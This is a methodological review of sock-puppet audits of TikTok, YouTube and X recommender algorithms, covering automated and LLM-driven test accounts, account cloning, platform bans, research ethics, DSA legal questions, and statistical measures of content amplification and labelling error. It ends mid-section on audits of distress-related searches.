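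A language model can classify each item by its meaning. Kaplan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo the text that accompanies each video and asked whether the video was on topic. Its answers matched human labels about 94% to 96% of the time, but it missed roughly a fifth of the cooking videos, so the accounts skipped videos they should have watched and the final count was too low. Pecher and colleagues used the later GPT-4.1 and added a transcript of the audio, which improved the classification of a video's stance more than that of its topic.

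Neither set-up gave the model the video's images while the account was scrolling. This matters little for cooking videos, but it could matter a lot for self-harm or sexualised videos with harmless captions and no speech. Using the same model to steer the account and label the results also makes errors harder to notice. If the model misclassifies a video debunking a conspiracy theory as promoting it, the account watches it, the feed adapts, and the researcher counts the video as conspiratorial.

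In these studies the model only sorted videos, and a fixed rule decided what to do with them. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, GPT-4o played 14 personas on X, based on US census data and a survey of political types, and itself chose whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers changed an account's stated age but kept the instructions the same, so they could separate X's response to age from its response to behaviour.

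The accounts were less lifelike than the personas suggest. They opened the replies to 57% of posts and followed 13 authors in about 243,000 decisions. The model also had no memory of earlier posts, so repetition in the feed could not affect its decisions.

Better instructions may not fix this. *Benchmarking Living-Screen-Native GUI Agents on Short-Video Platforms* (2026) tested models on tasks that require watching short videos, and found that they often watched too little or too much. When the researchers told one model to do as people do, glancing at each video and watching longer only if it was useful, its success rate fell from 65.6% to 59.4%. Personas may also influence agents less than researchers hope. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that persona descriptions did not help predict which forums agents would engage with on Moltbook, a social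 network for AI agents. Agents on a network without people may behave differently from agents on X.

People who run test accounts by hand understand images, jokes and sarcasm, and they react to the feed as a whole. But they get tired, become curious and change their minds, so they can't repeat a session exactly. Manual testing also takes a lot of time. Pecher and colleagues ran 64 accounts for 15 days and four for nine days, at up to about an hour a day. The same scrolling could have taken people nearly 1,000 hours, and much of it would have been through conspiracy theories.

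| Who drives the account | Realism | Cost | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Low, since every matching item gets the same reaction | Low per account, but the code needs frequent repair | High for the account's behaviour, though the feed will differ |
| Language model | Better at recognising content, still unlike a person in timing and memory | A charge for each item, plus work to check the model's judgements | Good as long as the same version of the model is available |
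| Person | Highest | High, with exposure to harmful material | Low |

Some studies combine these approaches. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, for example, used scripted YouTube accounts that replayed what real people had watched. A script or a model that sorts videos is usually enough to test whether a recommender responds to an interest in betting. Realism matters more when the researcher wants to estimate how much betting content an actual user would see.

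### Account cloning

Suppose the researcher wants to know what would happen if Marta tapped "Not Interested" on betting videos instead of skipping them. Comparing two ordinary accounts wouldn't isolate the effect of the tap. TikTok's recommendations are partly random, so after a few hundred videos the accounts have different histories even if they followed the same rule. A later difference between their feeds could come from either the tap or the history.

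Cloning removes differences in viewing history between test accounts. Kaplan and colleagues sent TikTok the original account's record of watched and skipped videos on behalf of each clone, without playing the videos on the clones. One clone could then skip betting videos while another marked them "Not Interested", and the researchers could compare what each received next.

To check that the cloning worked, the researchers had one account watch cooking videos from its feed and made four clones of it. They then retrieved the next 200 videos that TikTok would show to the original, each clone and three blank accounts. They sent no reactions, because scrolling through the videos would have changed the feeds. All four clones got many more cooking videos than the blank accounts, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish the clones from the original or from one another.

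This is good evidence that an interest carries over, but it comes from one history on one harmless topic. The test was also fairly coarse. If about 30% of the videos were about cooking, the test could have missed a gap of ten percentage points between two accounts.

The technique could copy viewing in the feed but not searches. In the main experiments, the original accounts had searched for their topic, so the clones lacked the first 25 videos that the originals had watched. Comparing clones with each other is still fair because they all lacked the same videos, but comparing a clone with its original would be less fair.

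### How the set-up changes the answer

Two YouTube audits from 2022 and 2023 reached opposite conclusions about which way the platform leans politically. Chandio and colleagues point out that the audits also differed in how they kept an account's history, how much of each video the accounts watched and which video the accounts started from. The researchers changed these choices one at a time to find out how much they matter.

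The researchers first had each account watch 32 training videos, either fringe videos averaging about 25,000 views or mainstream ones on the same subjects averaging about 5.9 million. The account then opened a starting video on a different topic and followed YouTube's recommendations for ten steps. Because accounts with the same set-up can also differ by chance, the researchers compared the differences between set-ups with the differences within each set-up.

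Changing the starting video shifted the recommended videos' average view count by 1.5 to 2.9 million beyond chance, while changing all 32 training videos shifted it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. A researcher who trains an account on extremist videos and then starts from a popular film trailer could therefore wrongly conclude that the training hardly matters.

However, these recommendations came from the list that YouTube shows beside a video, which is meant to follow on from what is playing. The homepage has no current video, so a longer history may matter more there. *Empire Amplifier* recorded the homepage, search results, autoplay and the list beside the video separately, so readers can see where each recommendation came from.

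The number of steps also affects the results. Videos recommended directly after the starting video averaged 13.7 million views, compared with 6.0 million at the tenth step, where recommendations also came from a narrower range of channels. Researchers could therefore report that YouTube favours popular videos or that it drifts toward niche ones, depending on how many steps they run.

Several other choices made no significant difference. Signed-in accounts got much the same recommendations as browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies, and watching 10% of each training video had about the same effect as watching 25%. Chandio and colleagues therefore recommend the options that take less effort, but the evidence is weak because most of these comparisons had only four sets of recommendations on each side. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of watching half of each video rather than a quarter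 ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million views, so the effect could be as large as that of the training videos.

Such findings also do not carry over to other platforms. On TikTok, Mosnar and colleagues found that viewing time had a strong effect when an account played a video four times, but little effect when it watched only part of one. Chandio and colleagues suspect that YouTube registers a view after about 30 seconds. An account reaches that point after watching ten per cent of a five-minute video, whereas many TikTok videos last less than 30 seconds.

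The website and the app may also differ. About two thirds of TikTok's traffic comes from mobile devices, yet most audits use the website because it is easier to automate. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the viewing histories were almost exactly right, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok may therefore have ignored these signals, and an audit might have found that likes had a weak effect only because the website doesn't record them. The audits by Pecher and colleagues and by Solarova and colleagues also relied partly on likes made through the website, although their accounts watched the videos too.

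### When the platform notices

Platforms look for automated accounts because spammers and propagandists use them. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts toward the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to abandon the audit there. Later in 2025 and in early 2026, Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts on TikTok without losing any.

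Bans can bias the results as well as shrink the sample. If the platform removes more accounts from one condition than from another, the remaining accounts are no longer comparable. Most of the 15 later bans hit accounts that only watched videos and never liked or followed anything. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* planned 1,120 accounts, got 826 running, and kept them active for an average of 13 days out of a possible 24. It found no sign that accounts with a changed age, gender or location dropped out sooner than the others.

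Accounts that the platform suspects are bots but doesn't ban are a harder problem. The platform may show them a different feed or ignore their reactions, in which case researchers would be measuring how it treats bots. Researchers can find missing actions by comparing their own log with the data the platform holds on each account. They could also compare the results with those from a few accounts run by people on ordinary phones.

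### Protecting other people

Test accounts must not search for, view, like or share sexual abuse images of children, whatever the research question. Such images are illegal to view or possess in many countries, and good intentions are generally no defence. If they appear anyway, the researcher should stop the session and report them through the proper channel.

Researchers therefore use lawful topics as stand-ins, as Kaplan and colleagues did with cooking and sports betting. These tests can show how the recommender learns and drops an interest, but not how well the platform filters self-harm or child abuse material, because those filters don't apply to topics like cooking. A feed that quickly fills with betting is a reason to ask whether the platform also serves worse material, but doesn't prove that it does.

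Test accounts also affect the platform being studied. Every view can make a video look more popular, and the accounts in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* gave about 14,000 likes. Kaplan and colleagues' accounts never liked, commented or followed. Mosnar and colleagues kept the number of accounts low, undid whatever they could afterwards, and concentrated on popular videos, where a few extra views are negligible. This last precaution is hardest to follow when studying fringe videos, which need it most because a video with a few hundred views can gain noticeably from a test with dozens of accounts.

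The people who label the videos need protection too. Pecher and colleagues collected more than 80,000 different videos and left most of the labelling to a language model, which spared people from watching them. The researchers did all the manual labelling themselves, following advice from ethics experts on their well-being. An ethics committee approved the project, and the team identified 36 possible risks in workshops with legal and ethics experts. Short shifts and the option to read a transcript instead of watching would be sensible additions for more disturbing topics.

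### Whether it is legal

Automated accounts usually break a platform's terms of service. Mosnar et al. and Pecher et al. argue that Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act permits them when the research concerns systemic risks, such as the spread of harmful content. The article requires very large platforms and search engines (those that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month) to give researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, access to data that is publicly accessible on their interface. In August 2026 the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of designated services, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

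The argument goes further than the wording of Article 40(12), which covers access to public data and doesn't mention invented users. A feed that only one signed-in account can see is not obviously public. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) says only that the right potentially includes scraping, the automated collection of data from web pages, and *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) still proposes that the law explicitly permit it. Article 40(12) also concerns risks within the EU, while Pecher and colleagues' accounts connected through US addresses. European researchers have a reasonable case, but they should get legal advice before relying on it.

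Official data access can't fully replace test accounts. A platform's research interface can show which videos exist, but as Mosnar and colleagues note, it doesn't reveal how the algorithm behaves. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national regulator can request non-public data, which could include more about the recommender.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reports that a law clinic checked the study's plans, and cites a US court ruling, *Sandvig v. Barr*, in support of breaking terms of service for research. That case was about criminal liability under federal computer law, so a platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

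The EU has begun to enforce researchers' access to platform data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching its transparency obligations. In July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply with the rules on transparency and researchers' access to data, and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). In September 2026 the US government backed Elon Musk's court challenge to the fine, and the EU said it would defend its decision (ABC News, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

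## How to measure whether similar content has risen

In a hypothetical audit of a video app, twenty accounts watch every betting video they are shown to the end and skip everything else. Twenty control accounts do the same with gardening videos. The researcher treats videos that encourage gambling as harmful and counts how many appear among 200 videos shown to each account before any account has shown an interest, then among another 200 two weeks later.

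| | Harmful share at the start | Harmful share at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated accounts | 2% | 12% | +10 points |
| Controls | 2% | 3% | +1 point |

The difference in differences is the treated accounts' change minus the controls' change: (12 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 9 percentage points. The controls' one-point rise represents whatever changed for everybody, such as the start of a football tournament. The ratio to control is the treated accounts' final share divided by the controls' final share: 12/3 = 4. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* subtracts 1 from such a ratio and reports the result as a percentage, which here would be 300% amplification.

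The difference measures how much more harmful content a person sees. With shares of 12% and 3%, someone who scrolls through 200 videos sees 18 more harmful ones. The ratio measures how many times more common the content is. It is 4 in this example, but it would also be 4 with shares of 0.4% and 0.1%, which is less than one extra video in 200. The two measures can rank topics differently. In the X audit, toxic posts had the larger relative rise (39%, against 14% for political posts), but the share of political posts rose by more percentage points (about 5, against 1.5) because they were already more common.

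Ratios also become unreliable when the control's share is close to zero. If 1% of a control's videos are harmful, a sample of 200 has about a one in seven chance of containing none, which would leave the ratio undefined. The X audit therefore uses differences when it compares accounts day by day.

Both calculations depend on an assumption about what would have happened without the interest in betting. Using the difference means assuming that the treated accounts' share would have risen by one percentage point, as the controls' share did. Using the ratio of growth rates means assuming that it would have grown by half. The two assumptions give the same result here because both groups started at 2%. If the treated accounts had started at 4%, the first assumption would put them at 5% and the second at 6%. Assigning accounts to groups at random keeps the starting shares close, provided the researcher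 takes the first count before seeding, since a later count would include some of the rise.

Gardening controls also have a drawback, because gardening videos leave less room in their feeds for other topics. If gardening fills half of the feed, a betting share of 3% overall is 6% of the remaining videos. The researcher should report both figures. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* has this problem because TikTok removed the study's neutral accounts. One of its baselines for gaming accounts is the share of gaming videos in the feeds of food accounts, and about half of the videos those accounts saw were about food.

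### Following the share over time

A count at the start and one at the end leave out everything in between. The usual way to fill the gap is a moving window, which gives the harmful share among the w videos around each point in the feed:

r(t) = (harmful videos in the window around video t) / w

With a window of 20 videos, a single harmful video moves the share by 5 percentage points. A window of 200 is steadier but makes sudden changes look gradual. If a window of 100 is centred on each video, as in the TikTok study, a jump at video 200 begins to show at around video 150.

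Net change is the final harmful share minus the starting harmful share. Cumulative exposure is the number of harmful videos shown over the whole period, or their share of all videos shown. Suppose each treated account sees 2,000 videos, and the harmful share rises from 2% to 12%, a net change of 10 percentage points. If the rise happens after the first 200 videos, the account sees 220 harmful videos in total. If it happens just before the last 200, the account sees 60.

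*User-Side Interventions Reduce Harmful Content Exposure in Algorithmic Feeds* (Li, Chhabra and Wojcieszak, 2026) uses both measures on YouTube. Downranking harmful videos had no significant effect on net change in the list of videos to watch next, but in one group of accounts it lowered the harmful share of that list over the whole period from 1.06% to 0.80%.

For a test account, a count of videos is a better measure of exposure than time spent, which mostly reflects the script. If an account watches 12 betting videos for a minute each and skips 88 others after two seconds, betting makes up 12% of its feed but about 80% of its viewing time.

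To estimate when the share starts to climb, researchers use change-point detection. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes these methods in terms of a cost function, a search method, and a constraint on the number of changes. In the simplest version, software counts each harmful video as 1 and every other video as 0, tries every point where the feed could be split in two, and keeps the split with the smallest total squared difference between the videos and the average on their side. If 2 of the first 100 videos and 20 of the next 100 are harmful, using separate averages of 2% and 20% instead of a single average of 11% reduces the total squared error from 19.6 to 18.0.

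Extra splits never make the fit worse, so the researcher must either set a penalty for each split or fix the number of splits. Software that must find one change will find one in any feed, so the researcher should run it on the controls too. Using the share before the detected change as the baseline, as the TikTok study does, can also bias the result. If the method picks a point with few matching videos before it and many after it, chance alone can make the baseline too low and the measured amplification too high.

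None of these measures captures escalation, meaning a rise in how extreme the videos are. The researcher could score betting videos from 1 for a casual tip to 3 for someone staking their rent, and track the average score separately from the share. Pecher and colleagues similarly track how much of the feed is about a polarising topic separately from whether those videos support or oppose it, which they score from −1 to 1.

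An average score can mislead when mild videos disappear. If the number of mild videos in a feed falls from 20 to 4 while the number of extreme ones stays at 4, the average rises from 1.3 to 2.0, although the user sees no more extreme videos. Researchers should therefore report the number of extreme videos per 100 shown alongside the average. The account also has to skip the extreme videos, because once it has watched one, similar videos are no longer more extreme than what it has engaged with.

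### The account changes the feed it measures

Everything an account watches or skips affects what the app shows it next, so the recommender and the account's rule produced the 9 points together over two weeks. A rule that sent stronger signals might well produce a larger number. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, the accounts liked and rewatched every matching video and followed its creator, which few people do.

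An account's reactions to other topics also matter. Pecher and colleagues seeded some accounts with one polarising topic but also had them watch any cooking videos that appeared. For three of the four topics, cooking came to dominate the feed. TikTok may have been suppressing those three topics, but the accounts were also signalling an interest in cooking.

For the final count, the researcher could give both groups the same rule, such as leaving every video after two seconds. But the accounts that had been watching betting videos would then appear to lose interest in them, and the share of betting videos may fall during the count. Where technically possible, the researcher can avoid this by retrieving the upcoming videos without sending any reactions, as Kaplan and colleagues did to check their clones.

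### Labelling, and why small errors matter

Once the researcher has settled what counts as harmful, at least two people label the same sample of videos without knowing which account saw them. With rare content, the percentage of videos on which they agree is almost useless. If each person marks 3 videos in 100 as harmful and they choose different ones, they agree on 94 videos but not on a single harmful one. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

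κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two people's labels agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two people each mark 3% of videos but never the same ones, they agree on 94% of videos. They would agree on 0.03 × 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.2%, if they marked videos at random, so κ is about −0.03.

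A language model can label far more videos than people can, but its labels need checking against theirs. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest compares its model's labels with the majority vote of three people before launching a measurement. Pinterest keeps checking after launch because the model, the policy and the content can all change.

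Suppose the model catches 90% of harmful videos (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). If the true share is p, the measured share is 0.90p + 0.03(1 − p). Solving for p gives

p = (measured share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

If the model flags 5% of the videos, the true share is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%. Out of 1,000 videos, the model catches 21 of the 23 harmful ones and flags 29 of the 977 harmless ones. Most flagged videos are therefore harmless, even though the model labels 97% of all videos correctly. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978.

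False positives matter more when the harm is rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views go to content that breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. High accuracy on test data doesn't rule out this problem. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on a balanced set of harmful and harmless videos, and it was right about 93.9% of held-out videos. It flagged 0.93% of the videos in YouTube's list of next videos when there was no intervention, so its false-positive rate there can't have been much higher than that. But at a rate of 0.9%, almost none of the flagged videos would have been harmful.

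Comparisons between groups are less affected by these errors. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the false positives cancel when we subtract one share from the other. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, shows that the measured difference then equals the true difference multiplied by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the betting audit, with rates of 0.90 and 0.01, a measured difference of 9 points implies a true difference of 9/0.89, or 10.1 points. The ratio changes much more, from 4 to (12 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 5.5.

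But the error rates may well differ between feeds. A feed that has adapted to an interest in betting probably also has more match predictions, which a model can easily misclassify as betting tips. Dobi and colleagues report that false positives at Pinterest are typically borderline material. If the false-positive rate were 4% in the treated accounts' final feeds and 1% everywhere else, the true difference would be about 7 points instead of 10. The researcher should therefore estimate the error rates from random samples of each group's feed.

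These estimates need large samples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to find overlapping comments in reviews of scientific papers, tested the model on 94 negative cases and found three errors. That is a false-positive rate of 3.2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. In the example where the model flagged 5% of videos, the true share could then be anywhere from zero to 4.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction is least stable when the true-positive and false-positive rates are close together.

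The study of reviewers includes this uncertainty in its result by repeating its calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the error rates and the sample of papers. An audit can do the same with accounts instead of papers.

### How much evidence one feed contains

It has to redraw whole accounts because the videos in one feed aren't independent. If an account happens to get a betting video early and watches it, more will probably follow, while an identical account that gets its first one later may lag behind. The design effect is the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance, and therefore the number of videos a study needs. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

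1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of videos per account. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures how alike the videos in one feed are compared with videos from different feeds, and is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if each feed is uniform. For 200 videos and ρ = 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or about 5. The 4,000 videos that twenty accounts see are then worth about 800 independent ones. The 9-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 12 points, compared with 8 to 10 if every video were independent.

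Scrolling longer on each account adds little information. At ρ = 0.02, 200 videos from one account give as much information as 40 independent videos, and 2,000 give as much as 49. Adding accounts is far more effective. The table shows how many accounts each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, if each account sees 200 videos.

| True final shares, controls and treated | If videos were independent | With ρ = 0.02 |
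|---|---|---|
| 3% and 12% | 1 | 4 |
| 3% and 6% | 4 | 19 |
| 3% and 4% | 27 | 132 |

For real feeds, ρ depends heavily on timing. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, the share of gaming videos in 14 accounts with the same instructions ranged from 53% to 92%, which implies a ρ of about 0.11 and a design effect of about 23 for 200 videos. The share was at most 66% in every account that started in June and at least 76% in every account that started later. Comparing only accounts that started on the same day lowers ρ to about 0.02. This is a rough estimate from seven pairs of accounts, but it strongly supports running treated and control accounts at the same time.

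Tests that pool videos and ignore which account each came from produce confidence intervals that are too narrow and p-values that are too small. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains the same problem for patients who share a clinic. Pecher and colleagues added up the video counts from accounts with the same interest for each half-hour interval, and report p-values as small as 10⁻³⁵ for groups of four accounts. The differences they found are large and may well be real, but four accounts are too few to justify that much certainty about how TikTok treats such users.

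The simplest remedy is to reduce each account to one number, such as its change in harmful share, and compare the twenty treated numbers with the twenty control numbers. A permutation test does this by shuffling the group labels and counting how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. With three accounts per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so a two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that two common, more elaborate models gave too many false alarms with as many as 70 clusters, unless the analyst applied a correction for small samples.

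Accounts can also resemble each other because they share instructions. The audit of X spread its accounts over only 14 personas, so when it compares the two feeds, it resamples whole personas rather than individual accounts.

### Changing one attribute and keeping the behaviour

So far the two groups have differed in what they watch. A researcher may instead want to know whether the app shows more betting to a 19-year-old than to a 45-year-old who behaves in the same way. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* defines the quantity to estimate as

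Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y is the outcome, such as the share of the feed that is harmful, and E is its average over many accounts. S is the attribute the platform can see, here an age of 19 (s₁) or 45 (s₀). π is the behaviour policy, the complete rule for how an account reacts to whatever appears, and it is the same in both terms.

Ordinary audits often change the stated age and the script together, giving the younger account a young person's script and the older account an older person's. Suppose the young script yields 12% harmful videos at a stated age of 19 and 9% at a stated age of 45, while the older script yields 4% at 45. An audit comparing the 19-year-old with the young script to the 45-year-old with the older script would find a difference of 8 percentage points, of which 3 come from the platform's response to age and 5 from the scripts.

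Accounts that follow the same π can still take different actions. If the app shows the 19-year-old a few more betting videos on the first day, the same rule produces more betting views, which lead to further betting recommendations. Δ includes both the initial difference and this feedback, so it measures the total effect of the stated age over the length of the audit and could grow if the audit ran longer.

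Δ can also differ from one policy to another. On X, changing the stated age, the location or the gender implied by the display name had little effect on average across the personas. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 estimated effects were significant at the 5% level, about twice the number expected by chance, and they pointed in different directions. An average alone would not have shown this variation. The audit used at most 20 accounts per combination, too few to establish which of the 26 effects are real.

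### What a positive or a null result allows a tester to conclude

If the 9-point difference remains after correcting for labelling errors and clustering, the researcher can conclude that the app responded to this behaviour by showing these accounts more gambling videos during those two weeks. The result does not establish whether the app also promotes gambling to everyone else, because the controls' rise from 2% to 3% could have come from the recommender, the tournament or creators posting more betting videos. It also does not establish how much gambling content real users see, since few people behave like the script.

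The meaning of a null result depends on how small a rise the audit could have detected. If the difference is half a percentage point with an interval from −2 to 3, the researcher can rule out a rise of more than 3 points, but not a rise of 2, which would double the original share. It also helps to run a few accounts that show an interest in something harmless and common, such as cooking. If cooking doesn't rise in their feeds either, the platform probably never registered the signals, and the audit can't show how it responds to an interest in betting. If cooking rises and betting doesn't, the platform may be limiting betting videos or may have too few to recommend.

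A count of zero does not rule out harmful videos. Suppose the model flags none of the 4,000 videos in the treated accounts' final feeds, which give about as much statistical information as 800 independent videos. If the model misses nothing, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95% limit on the harmful share at 3/800, or about 0.4%. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), however, a language model that checked the work of other AI agents caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and flagged nothing in one batch. If the labeller caught only a fifth of harmful videos, the limit would rise to about 1.9%, or up to 26 harmful videos a week for someone who scrolls through 200 a day.

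## What controlled audits found on TikTok, YouTube and X

The clearest results concern harmless topics. Between June and August 2024, *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* ran 42 accounts through US IP addresses. Fourteen had an interest in gaming, 14 in food and 14 in both. Each scrolled for about a week, and most saw between 2,000 and 3,500 videos. The accounts liked every video that matched their interests and skipped the others after 5% to 10% of their length.

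Gaming made up 67.4% of the gaming accounts' feeds, and food 52.3% of the food accounts' feeds. These shares began to rise after an average of about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Most feeds had started to change within the first 200 videos, or roughly an hour and a half of scrolling. The shares calculated from the paper's run-by-run tables are higher, about 75% and 64%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

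Even the gaming accounts still got videos on other topics. Once a feed had adapted, a gaming video followed another gaming video 68% of the time and followed any other video 67% of the time, so TikTok was showing gaming videos at a steady rate, almost regardless of what the account had just watched. Videos that matched an account's interest also had fewer likes than the rest of the feed, so the accounts were getting more niche videos in place of widely popular ones.

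The paper concludes that TikTok amplifies gaming more than food. Gaming did take up a larger share of the gaming accounts' feeds than food did of the food accounts' feeds, but which topic was amplified more depends on the baseline. According to the tables, gaming made up 3.0% of the food accounts' feeds, and food made up 1.7% of the gaming accounts' feeds. Relative to those baselines, food rose by a larger factor. Leaving out the videos that matched each account's own interest raises the baselines to 8.5% for gaming and 7.0% for food, which means both topics rose about ninefold.

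On average, the accounts with two interests saw far more gaming than food, but few were close to that average. Gaming dominated in 11 accounts and food in three. One account's feed was 81% food and 0.6% gaming, while another's was 79% gaming and 1% food, although both followed the same instructions. One interest can therefore crowd out another even when the platform has no reason to suppress either.

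After trying a wider range of topics, the researchers chose gaming and food because both are common on TikTok. The 66-video figure is therefore a poor guide to how quickly the app would learn an interest in a rare topic, and the constant likes probably sped up the learning too.

### Politics stayed and vaccines faded

Pecher and colleagues used a similar approach on divisive topics. In September 2025 they ran 64 TikTok accounts with interests in US politics, vaccination, climate change or flat-earth belief. They split the accounts on each topic evenly between the two sides. Every account also watched cooking videos, which served as the harmless comparison.

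They started 32 of these accounts with 25 cooking videos and 25 on the contested topic. The two subjects together soon made up around 70% of the feed, but nearly all of those videos were about cooking. After three days, the researchers had the accounts search for and watch another 25 videos on the contested topic, which made little difference.

The other 32 accounts started with the contested topic alone. For US politics, the feed adapted after the first day. Politics and cooking together then made up 60% to 80% of the feed, with cooking at about a quarter of all videos, and the balance between them held for the full 15 days. The share of matching videos fell to about 20% near the end of the third and sixth days, then recovered each time. A test run only at one of those times would have found little sign that the feed had adapted.

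The vaccine accounts received a few videos on their topic early on and then almost none, and the climate accounts received hardly any at all. Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days. Over the whole period, the eight US politics accounts received 5,117 videos on their topic, the eight flat-earth accounts 735, the eight vaccine accounts 126 and the eight climate accounts six. An appendix gives lower totals of 3,010, 472, 121 and three. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the order of the topics is the same in both sets.

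On some topics, the side an account had watched also affected how many videos it saw. Accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos saw an average of two vaccine videos in 15 days. Accounts that had watched videos debunking flat-earth claims saw an average of eight on that topic, while accounts that had watched videos by believers saw many more, mostly by other believers. In US politics, accounts on both sides saw similar numbers of political videos, mostly from their own side, and the balance didn't change over time.

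In January 2026 the researchers added four accounts that watched both sides of US politics equally. Their feeds leaned heavily against Donald Trump and the right, and the anti-Trump share of political videos rose from about 85% to 90% over nine days (from −0.7 to −0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1). However, Ibrahim and colleagues, as summarised by Pecher and colleagues, audited TikTok during the 2024 presidential race and found that it favoured Republican content even for accounts that had started with left-leaning videos. Events, the supply of videos and the test accounts all differed between the two audits, so neither result is good evidence of a permanent political lean.

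### Suppression, supply or popularity

At least three things could explain why TikTok learned some interests so much better than others. TikTok may deliberately hold back vaccine and climate videos. It may have few such videos to recommend. Or cooking may be so popular that the system predicts almost anyone will watch it, especially an account that already does.

To test the last two explanations, Pecher and colleagues looked up how many videos carried each topic's ten most common hashtags.

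| Topic | Videos with the top ten hashtags | Videos shown to the eight accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 177.6 million | not comparable |
| US politics | 31.1 million | 5,117 |
| Vaccines | 22.3 million | 126 |
| Climate change | 1.2 million | 6 |
| Flat earth | 0.6 million | 735 |

US politics had 1.4 times as many tagged videos as vaccines, but TikTok recommended it about 40 times as often. The flat earth had less than a thirtieth as many tagged videos as vaccines but appeared nearly six times as often. The number of videos on a topic therefore can't fully explain how often TikTok recommends it. The paper's summary describes cooking and US politics as similarly popular, and does the same for vaccines and the flat earth, but its own figures contradict this.

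The check can't establish that TikTok suppressed anything. A hashtag total includes old videos and videos from every country, counts a video twice if it carries two of the tags, and combines both sides of an argument. If most vaccine videos encourage vaccination, an account looking for videos that discourage it has far fewer than 22 million to find. The total also doesn't measure how likely people who watched one such video were to watch another, which is what collaborative filtering depends on. A small community of flat-earth enthusiasts who watch each other's videos to the end may give a recommender a stronger pattern than many people who each saw one vaccine clip.

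The accounts' behaviour could also have produced part of the result. They skipped videos on their own topic that took the opposing side, but liked every cooking video. An anti-vaccine account that mostly received pro-vaccine videos would therefore have skipped most videos about vaccines, and TikTok's algorithm could have treated this as dislike of the whole subject. One harmless interest similarly crowded out another in the gaming and food audit, but which one dominated varied by account. Cooking beat all four contested topics when each pair had an equal start, so something systematic was favouring it. The enormous supply of cooking videos is an obvious possible cause.

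Pecher and colleagues found some direct evidence of moderation. When they prepared their searches, TikTok often answered queries about climate change with a notice that the topic was unavailable because of its nature. TikTok may well restrict the topic in its feed too. But the flat-earth believers saw more on their topic than the debunkers did, and they should have seen less if TikTok were suppressing misinformation in general. The results fit a policy aimed at particular subjects better than a general one. Suppression is also hard to distinguish from a low supply of videos, because removing videos reduces the supply.

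A better test would leave out cooking and include a harmless topic about as rare as vaccines, such as a minor sport. If the sport filled its accounts' feeds and vaccines did not, rarity would not plausibly explain the difference. Until someone runs such a test, it would be unwise to infer from the vaccine result that TikTok's safeguards work, or from the gaming result that a self-harm feed would form after 66 videos.

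### Distress and other harmful topics

Two audits from 2026 tested more sensitive material. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts in the United States during the first week of January. On the first day, half of the accounts searched with phrases that expressed distress, and half searched for help or advice. Each account watched 14 of its search results for 10 to 15 seconds apiece.

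After that, each account saw 40 videos a day from its feed and followed one of three rules. Engaged accounts watched videos about mental health for an extra 25 seconds and skipped the rest. Avoidant accounts did the reverse. Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. No account liked or followed anything.

| Behaviour after the search | Mental-health share (distress / help search) | Potentially harmful share (distress / help search) |
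|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 45% / 45% | 27% / 18% |
| Passive | 20% / 16% | 19% / 13% |
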